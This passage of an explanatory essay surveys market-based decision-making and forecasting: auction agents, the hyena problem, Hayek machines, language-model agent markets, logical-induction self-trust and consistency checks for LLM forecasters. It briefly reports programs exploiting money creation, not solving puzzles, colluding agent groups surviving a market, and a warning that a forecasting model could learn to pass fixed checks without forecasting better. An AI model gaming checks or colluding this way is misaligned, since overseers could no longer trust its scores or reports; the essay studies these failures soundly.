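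Learning theory usually judges a decision-making agent by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned from the best alternative. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this standard because a reward may depend on what kind of agent is choosing. In one of their examples, the agent can take a sure 0.5 or an option that would pay 1 only if the agent's program takes the sure 0.5, so an agent that takes the second option always gets 0. Their agent learns to take the 0.5, although this gives it a regret of 0.5 in every round.

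Minimising regret can even mean earning as little as possible. In a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, the agent picks option 1 with probability $p$. Option 1 pays $\tfrac14+\tfrac p2$, and option 2 pays $\tfrac p4$ more. An agent that always picks option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always picks option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25. Some philosophers defend picking option 2, so this example won't persuade everyone. In the first example, an agent can also keep its regret low by randomising in a way the environment can't foresee, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require that.

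### Games between two such agents

Two of these agents can also play a game in which each agent's reward depends on both choices. In the limit, each earns at least as much as its best fixed choice would guarantee against any play by the other. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of joint play that gives both of them more than this guaranteed amount.

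One such pattern is cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. The agents can keep cooperating even though a hypothesis could recommend defecting and promise 1.

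In the proof, both agents estimate 0.5 and cooperate in, say, 95 percent of rounds. In the remaining rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise it more than 0.5 while the other defects. When the agent tests the hypothesis that promised 1 for defecting, it receives only 0.2. The hypothesis's record therefore falls by 0.8 with every test, and the agent may go on rejecting it. The proof gives the agents a shared source of randomness so that tests and punishments coincide. It shows that cooperation is compatible with the two requirements, but not that two agents running ordinary auctions would reach it.

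### Plans that take several steps

An agent that considers only the immediate reward will never accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, a forum post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel based on joint thinking with Sam Eisenstat, examines the problems with extending the auction to longer plans. If hypotheses bid for each step separately, another hypothesis can wreck a plan by slightly outbidding its owner for one essential step. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore considers letting a hypothesis buy a whole sequence of actions for a lump sum. Oesterheld and colleagues also mention auctions for combinations of decisions as a possible extension.

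The designer then has to decide whether the owner of a plan must sell it when another hypothesis offers more. If owners can refuse, a hypothesis that starts rich could buy control far into the future at low prices and use the steady income to keep other hypotheses out.

If owners must sell, they can be exploited by a bidder the post calls a hyena. Suppose an action on day 1 leads to a fair coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible hypothesis should be willing to pay up to 10 for it. But a hyena can wait for the toss and buy the plan, for slightly over 10, only if the coin lands heads. The sensible hypothesis then receives about 10 after heads and 5 after tails, an average of 7.5. It will no longer pay more than 7.5, so the agent may choose another action worth only 8.

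The sensible hypothesis could protect itself by setting a separate price for each result of the toss. Gietelink Oldenziel finds this unsatisfying because the hypothesis would have to keep track of many details that don't affect the plan's average value. Another suggestion is a separate prediction market that supplies accurate beliefs to the bidders. But if the two markets are too closely linked, the problem of untested actions may come back.

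Competition between hyenas would also help. If a second hyena also sees the coin land heads, the two can bid the price up towards 15, which raises the sensible hypothesis's average receipts back towards 10. But this works only if the second hyena can afford such bids. If the auction caps bids by wealth, a rich hyena with poor rivals can keep the profit.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, suggest discouraging owners from refusing to sell by charging a small rent, a fixed fraction of the current owner's wealth at every step. At 1 percent, an owner with no income loses half its wealth in 69 steps, so it can't keep control indefinitely without earning anything.

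### Bucket brigades and Hayek machines

John Holland's classifier systems, learning systems from the 1980s, handle long plans by passing payments backward. Simple rules bid for the right to act, and the winners pay the rules that acted one step earlier. Holland called this the bucket brigade. If the last rule in a chain bids 9 and earns 10, the rule before it receives 9 for creating the situation, even though it never earns a reward directly.

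According to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), many of Holland's rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could also profit just by being active at the right moment, even if it did harm. In Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 systems, rules could not create money by trading with one another. Eric Baum's Hayek machine added property rights. One program at a time owns the whole world, and only the owner can act on it, collect rewards and sell it. *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996) reports that prices in this market come to estimate future reward.

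A program in the Hayek machine bids the smaller of its wealth and its estimate of the value of the state it would reach, as in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction. An owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs nothing because it pays itself. But it can't bid more than its wealth, so an owner that has spent most of its money can't refuse a high offer.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on puzzles in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving one block at a time. Starting from random programs, it learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks up to 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8. When programs could create money in their trades, they exploited this instead of solving the puzzles. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed and behaviour became nearly random. When the machine chose winners at random, with probability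 proportional to their bids, it never got beyond six blocks. The allowances in Oesterheld and colleagues' auction also create money, but at a rate that shrinks to zero, so they can't sustain a useless hypothesis.

Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (2001), had trouble reproducing the Hayek results. Their version of a later Hayek machine typically reached stacks of five blocks and then stalled. It did much better when they started it with five rules that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a solution for stacks of any height, but new programs slowed it down, probably because each newcomer automatically outbid the others. They then gave the machine one bit of memory so that it could tell apart two places in a small maze that looked the same, and it solved the maze after about 1,000 attempts. By then all the surviving programs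 were bidding 100, the size of the reward. Some had over nine times as much wealth as others, but wealth beyond what a program needs to make its full bid gives it no more control.

### Recent markets of language models

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the Hayek machine with language models. Each agent is the same model with different instructions, and its bid never changes. A newcomer bids slightly above its highest competitor, so it wins its first auction and gets at least one test. Wealth doesn't limit bids, but an agent that runs out of money leaves the market. Agents that bid too much go bankrupt, and newcomers with slightly higher bids displace those that bid too little.

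Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a recurring situation ends up at or below the value of the best available agent, with a gap no larger than the newcomers' largest premium. The theorem assumes that payoffs don't drift over time and that nearly optimal newcomers keep a positive chance of appearing. It doesn't rule out collusion, because payments within a colluding group cancel out and the group can survive as long as it doesn't lose money to outsiders overall.

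On a set of mathematics problems, a market of agents limited to short answers improved from 15.9 to 57.0 percent correct in its best run, but averaged 43.9 percent across runs. The same model working alone without that limit scored 51.9 percent. On financial research questions, the market averaged 52.5 percent and a single agent with all the tools scored 45. Introducing corrected versions of failed agents mattered far more in this experiment than the auction did. The market's average fell to 26 percent without the corrected agents and to 48 percent without the auction.

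Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to every tool, to see whether it would take over the financial market. It multiplied briefly, then dropped back to a single copy, while each group of specialists grew to between five and eight agents.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh would go further and divide the world into separate goods, so that a specialist needs to value only those it uses. An auctioneer would then have to find prices for many linked goods at once, which is often computationally intractable. They leave open whether such markets can guarantee every good policy a fair chance, as coverage does for one-step decisions.

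## What can a reasoner rely on if it must act before prices settle?

No theorem about logical inductors limits how wrong their prices can be on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days still leaves a logical inductor, so the prices for the first million days could be arbitrary. A reasoner that has to act on one of those days needs some other reason to trust a price, and it may find one in the bets that produced it.

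### Two markets with the same price

Suppose two markets of Kelly bettors each contain 100 dollars. In both, a share in the same sentence costs 70 cents and the wealth-weighted average belief is 0.70. In the agreeing market, a hundred traders have 1 dollar each, half with a belief of 0.68 and half with 0.72. In the lopsided market, one trader has 90 dollars and a belief of 0.75, while the others share 10 dollars and each have a belief of 0.25.

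Suppose also that the sentence belongs to a series of similar ones, and that the traders have the same beliefs about each.

| | Agreeing market | Lopsided market |
|---|---|---|
| Price now | 70.0 cents | 70.0 cents |
| Shares the buyers hold | 4.8 | 21.4 |
| Next price if the sentence is true | 70.1 cents | 73.2 cents |
| Next price if the sentence is false | 69.9 cents | 62.5 cents |

The lopsided market has more open bets because its traders disagree more. This disagreement also means that its price will move further when a result arrives, which a reasoner can't tell from the price alone.

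The rich trader's 90 dollars are evidence for its beliefs only if it won some of them on bets that have settled. Suppose it began with 10 dollars and won the other 80 from its rivals in this way. Its wealth relative to theirs has then risen from one ninth to nine, so the results so far favour its beliefs over theirs by 81 to 1. But if it began with 90 dollars and none of its bets have settled, the price mostly reflects how the designer distributed the money. The rich trader in the 5-and-10 example could stay in that position forever, because the market cancelled its bets on the untaken action.

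The logical induction criterion concerns only prices, so none of the theorems derived from it use the algorithm's records of budgets and open bets. A designer who wanted to use those records would need a separate argument for how to weigh them.

### Trust in later prices

A reasoner that can postpone its decision has another resource, its own later prices. Let $\phi_n$ be the $n$th sentence on a list that a polynomial-time program can write down, and let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

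$$\mathbb P_n(\phi_n)\approx\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big),$$

where $\mathbb E_n$ is an expectation calculated from the prices on day $n$, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Today's price is then already the average of the prices that the reasoner thinks it may list later.

To see why, suppose a share costs 60 cents today but the market's estimate of its later price is 70 cents. A trader can buy the share and sell a contract that pays the share's later price, for which it receives 70 cents. When the contract comes due, the trader sells the share and uses the proceeds to pay the contract holder. It keeps 10 cents whether the share's price has risen or fallen.

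This property doesn't require good forecasts. A reasoner that listed every sentence at 50 cents forever, and knew that it would, would have it too. It also doesn't tell the reasoner whether its later prices will be reliable on the occasions when it acts on them. For that, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version. Let $X_n$ be an uncertain quantity between 0 and 1, such as the payoff of a bet, and let $w$ be a weight between 0 and 1 that a program can calculate continuously from the prices up to the later day. Then

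$$\mathbb E_n\big(X_n\cdot w_{f(n)}\big)\approx\mathbb E_n\big(\mathbb E_{f(n)}(X_n)\cdot w_{f(n)}\big).$$

The weight might be 1 if the later estimate is above 0.7 and 0 if it is clearly below. Then the reasoner's estimate today for cases where its later estimate is high equals the average it expects to have later in those cases. It doesn't expect those high estimates to be too high.

The self-trust theorem applies this to the probability of a sentence. Roughly, if the reasoner supposes that its later price for $\phi$ will be above $p$, its probability for $\phi$ under that supposition is at least $p$, even if $\phi$ looks unlikely today.

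The theorem needs gradual weights because some sentences refer to the reasoner's own prices. Let $\phi$ be the sentence "the price of $\phi$ on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, $\phi$ is false, so a reasoner that supposes this should give $\phi$ a probability near zero, but self-trust with an exact cutoff would require at least one half. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this contradiction with a weight that rises smoothly around 50 cents. If the reasoner supposes only that the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it can't tell which side the price will fall on, so a probability of about one half is sensible.

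### What waiting is worth

These theorems can be used to value waiting. Suppose a reasoner can take either a sure 60 cents or a bet that pays 1 dollar if some sentence is true. The sentence's price is 70 cents today, and the reasoner expects it to be 90 cents next week with probability 0.6 or 40 cents with probability 0.4. The average of these is 70 cents, which matches today's price, as it should.

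If the reasoner chooses now, it takes the bet and expects 70 cents. If it waits, it can take the bet at a price of 90 cents and the sure payment at a price of 40, so it expects

$$0.6\times0.90+0.4\times0.60=0.78 .$$

The first term depends on the stronger theorem because the reasoner will take the bet only when the later price is high. The theorem lets it use that price as its expected payoff in those cases.

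Waiting is therefore worth 8 cents. If each day of delay costs 1 cent, the reasoner should wait for up to eight days. If the delay instead shrinks every payoff by 10 percent, waiting gives 70.2 cents, which is barely better than acting now. Waiting for a proof would be worth more, because the reasoner could then take the bet only if it was certain to win. Its expected payoff would be $0.7\times1+0.3\times0.6=0.88$ dollars, but the proof might take far longer than a week.

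When the bet looks better than a sure payment of $s$ today, the gain from waiting is

$$\mathbb E_n\big(\max(s-\mathbb P_{f(n)}(\phi_n),\,0)\big).$$

Only later prices below $s$ contribute to this sum. If next week's price were equally likely to be 65 or 75 cents, the reasoner would take the bet in both cases, so waiting would gain nothing. In the lopsided market from the earlier example, the next price may be 62.5 cents. If the alternative is a sure payment of 65 cents, waiting for one result before betting on the next sentence in the series is worth about three quarters of a cent in that market and nothing in the agreeing market.

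The probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 in the calculation are also today's prices, for sentences about next week's market, and a rich trader could distort them as easily as the 70-cent price. The theorems guarantee only that such errors eventually shrink, and no program can calculate when a logical inductor will come to believe each theorem. The reasoner has more reason to trust its prices if it has faced many similar decisions and the answers came promptly. It can then check how often its 70-cent bets paid off, and the theorem on unbiasedness from feedback applies.

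A reasoner using logical induction also can't choose what to think about while it waits. Garrabrant and colleagues list this ability among the things a good reasoner should have, but their algorithm doesn't provide it. Someone who needs an answer about Goldbach's conjecture has to run the whole market for another day, including all its trade in unrelated sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could direct the computation, using a partly trained logical inductor to judge which other facts are relevant, and that this program might sometimes find it best to train the inductor further.

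### When it pays to decide early

Waiting can also do harm if other people's behaviour depends on what the reasoner would do. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* includes an example with a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent learns the bit and takes either 5 or 10 dollars. A predictor doesn't know the bit but can work out what the agent would do in each case. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets a large reward, say 100 dollars, provided it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0.

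An agent that decides after learning the bit takes the 10 either way. If the bit is 0, no reward is available, and if it is 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done otherwise. It always gets 10 dollars. An agent that had committed itself beforehand to taking the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1 would average

$$\tfrac12\times5+\tfrac12\times(10+100)=57.50\ \text{dollars}.$$

Garrabrant compares this to keeping a secret. People who sometimes have secrets may benefit from behaving the same way when they have none, even if it has some disadvantages, and poker players do this constantly.

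*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) proposes a way for a logical inductor to make such commitments. To act on day $n$, the agent uses its prices from a much earlier day $f(n)$ to choose a policy, a program that takes the market's prices on day $n$ and returns an action. If $f(n)$ is $\log_2 n$, the agent chooses its policy for day 1,000,000 with the prices from day 20. Those prices are crude, but the policy can still use all the information in the prices from day 1,000,000. In the hidden-bit example, the early prices don't reveal the bit, so they favour the policy that averages 57.50 dollars.

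The early market has to estimate how well each policy would do on a day far in the future. Demski gives its traders exponential instead of polynomial time so that they can handle sentences about such distant days. He also makes the list of policies grow slowly. If the market estimated a thousand policies with random errors, the policy with the highest estimate would probably be one that it had overrated. A trader can correct this by betting that all the policies near the top are overrated, but only if the list is short enough for it to go through.

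The method also handles a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. The agent can take only a closed box, or also take a smaller sum beside it. The predictor puts money in the box if it is at least 95 percent sure that the agent will leave the smaller sum. An agent that thinks long enough can work out what the predictor did, and then has no reason to leave the smaller sum. If the agent chooses its policy early, the predictor can follow the same calculation and respond to that policy. The best policy is then to leave the smaller sum just over 95 percent of the time.

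With a slower-growing $f$, the agent chooses its policy using an earlier market, whose prices reflect fewer facts, so it can make more commitments of this kind. But its policies also take longer to become reasonable, and Demski offers no principle for choosing $f$. *Predictable Exploration* also leaves open how early to choose. It recommends deciding at the earliest stage where a sensible decision is possible, but adds that the meaning of "sensible" is unclear.

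In the comments on Demski's post, Richard Ngo asks whether an even earlier market could determine how to use the early one. Martín Soto replies that each extra layer gives more protection against learning too much, but makes the decision depend more on a market with very little information. He argues that no general solution exists, since anyone who knew exactly which facts to ignore would already have thought about them. His description of the trade-off seems right to me, though it leaves room for rules that work well in particular settings.

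The method fails on some problems no matter how slowly $f$ grows. In Troll Bridge, the early market eventually finds the proof against crossing too. The agent is also bound by the policy it chooses early. That policy might use the later market to look for a better policy and imitate it, but nothing guarantees that the agent will choose one that does.

### Trusting one's own later choices

To follow a plan with several steps, the reasoner must trust its later choices as well as its later prices. One example is an agent that each day picks whichever of two actions has the higher expected utility, and that can calculate the utility of any sequence of actions from a known formula. Under an extra assumption, this agent provably comes to rate its own next $c$ choices at least as highly as any $c$ choices that a polynomial-time program could make in its place.

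The proof goes one step at a time. The agent trusts its choice today because it picks the action it rates higher. It expects to do the same tomorrow, and since today's expectations match the average of tomorrow's, it can extend that trust by a day. The proof also assumes that the market gives "the agent does whatever it chooses" the same expected utility as the action the agent actually chooses. This must hold even if the agent's last $c$ actions had been different. There are $2^c$ possible histories of those actions, which is 1,024 for ten steps and over a billion for thirty.

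If the plans have a fixed number of steps, the market's errors on all these histories eventually become small together. If the plans get longer over time, new histories keep appearing, and there may never be a day when the market is accurate about all of them. Small doubts also add up over a long plan. An agent that is 99 percent sure it will carry out each step of a 100-step plan gives itself only a 37 percent chance of finishing, so it may choose a worse plan even though it would have finished this one.

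This kind of trust doesn't extend to a successor as powerful as the agent. The proof covers only rivals whose actions the agent can calculate in advance, and the agent can't do this for a program that consults the market's future prices. The agent also gets no experience of successors it never runs, just as the agent in the 5-and-10 example got no experience of taking the 10.

### Claims that never settle

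Many claims can never be verified or falsified, so waiting for a result is pointless. Bob's death would verify "Bob will die" and falsify "Bob is immortal", but no result will ever settle a claim about the value that an endless series of experiments will approach. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh design a market for such claims.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can converge to the right answer for every sentence in which "there is" and "for all" alternate up to four times. For example, a rule that pays according to the cases checked so far fails on the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number. The claim is false, but it is true of the numbers from 1 to 10, where 10 is the largest, and of those from 1 to any other limit, so the contract would be worth 1 dollar forever.

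A game replaces the missing result. The holder of a share in "there is a number such that..." must name a finite list of candidates. If the remaining claim begins with "for all", the opponent names a finite list of possible counterexamples. The two players continue until the remaining statement can be checked, and the winner gets 1 dollar. For the claim that there is a largest number, the holder might name 1,000. The opponent names 1,001 and wins, since 1,000 is not at least as large as 1,001.

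The wealth rule is stricter than Budgeter's. A trader can sell only shares it owns and must be able to pay cash for everything it buys. Exploitation also depends on cash alone, so holdings that would be valuable in some undecided world don't count.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that every price in this market converges. A claim's price converges to 1 dollar if some program can win the game for the claim's supporters against every opposing program, and to zero if some program can always win for the other side. They don't establish what the price converges to when neither side has such a program. A true claim can belong to this group if no program can find the right moves. The price of such a claim reflects how the market's players fare against one another, so a reasoner would be wrong to read it as the probability that the claim is true. In a real market, one side might also need more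 computation than the other to find good moves, which would distort the price.

### Measuring exploitability today

A reasoner can check immediately whether its prices are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) turns this check into a score for AI systems that predict events. The score is the largest profit a trader could be sure of making if the forecaster's probabilities were the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker.

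For a claim with probability $p$ and its denial with probability $q$, the sure profit in dollars is

$$-2\ln\Big(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\Big).$$

Suppose a forecaster who uses logarithmic pricing gives a claim 50 percent and its denial 60 percent. A trader can sell both until their prices are 44.9 and 55.1 cents, which add up to a dollar, and gain about 1 cent whether the claim is true or false. The forecaster loses more money on an error of the same size when a probability is close to 0 or 100 percent. If the forecaster had said 89 percent and 1 percent, the total would also be wrong by 10 points, but the trader's sure profit would be 5.7 cents.

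This score can grade a single day's prices, unlike the definition of exploitation in logical induction, which depends on whether profits grow without limit. The trader also doesn't need to risk anything or wait for the answer, so the usual problems of budgets and tied-up capital don't arise.

Paleka and colleagues built ten such checks and applied them to forecasters based on eight language models from 2024. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 more from news articles. A language model wrote logically related questions, which the forecasters answered separately. Because the original questions had known answers, the researchers could compare each forecaster's consistency with its accuracy, measured by average squared error.

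The table gives results for four of the checks. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows how often forecasts by OpenAI's o1-mini allowed a sure profit of at least 1 cent. Each cell gives the figure for the forecasting sites first, then the figure for news questions.

| Check | Correlation with forecasting error | Failures by o1-mini |
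|---|---|---|
| A claim and its denial add up to 1 | 0.60 / −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Rewording a claim doesn't change its probability | 0.57 / 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| A claim is no more probable than what it implies | 0.51 / 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 / 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 / 0.49 | |

The check on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy. The evidence for the ten checks combined is weaker than it looks, because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. The number of forecasters was also small.

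Making a forecaster more consistent didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices that would remain after a trader took its sure profit, and repeated this up to four times. The new forecasts did better on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on other checks or on the real outcomes. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to every question passes several checks perfectly.

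Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on fixed checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better. They suggest using an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail, much like the learning bettor in the later *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*. They also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so that people can compare forecasters years before the answers are known.

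Consistency checks can't detect a rich trader that keeps its prices consistent. In both markets where the claim is priced at 70 cents, its denial costs 30 cents, so the sure profit is zero.
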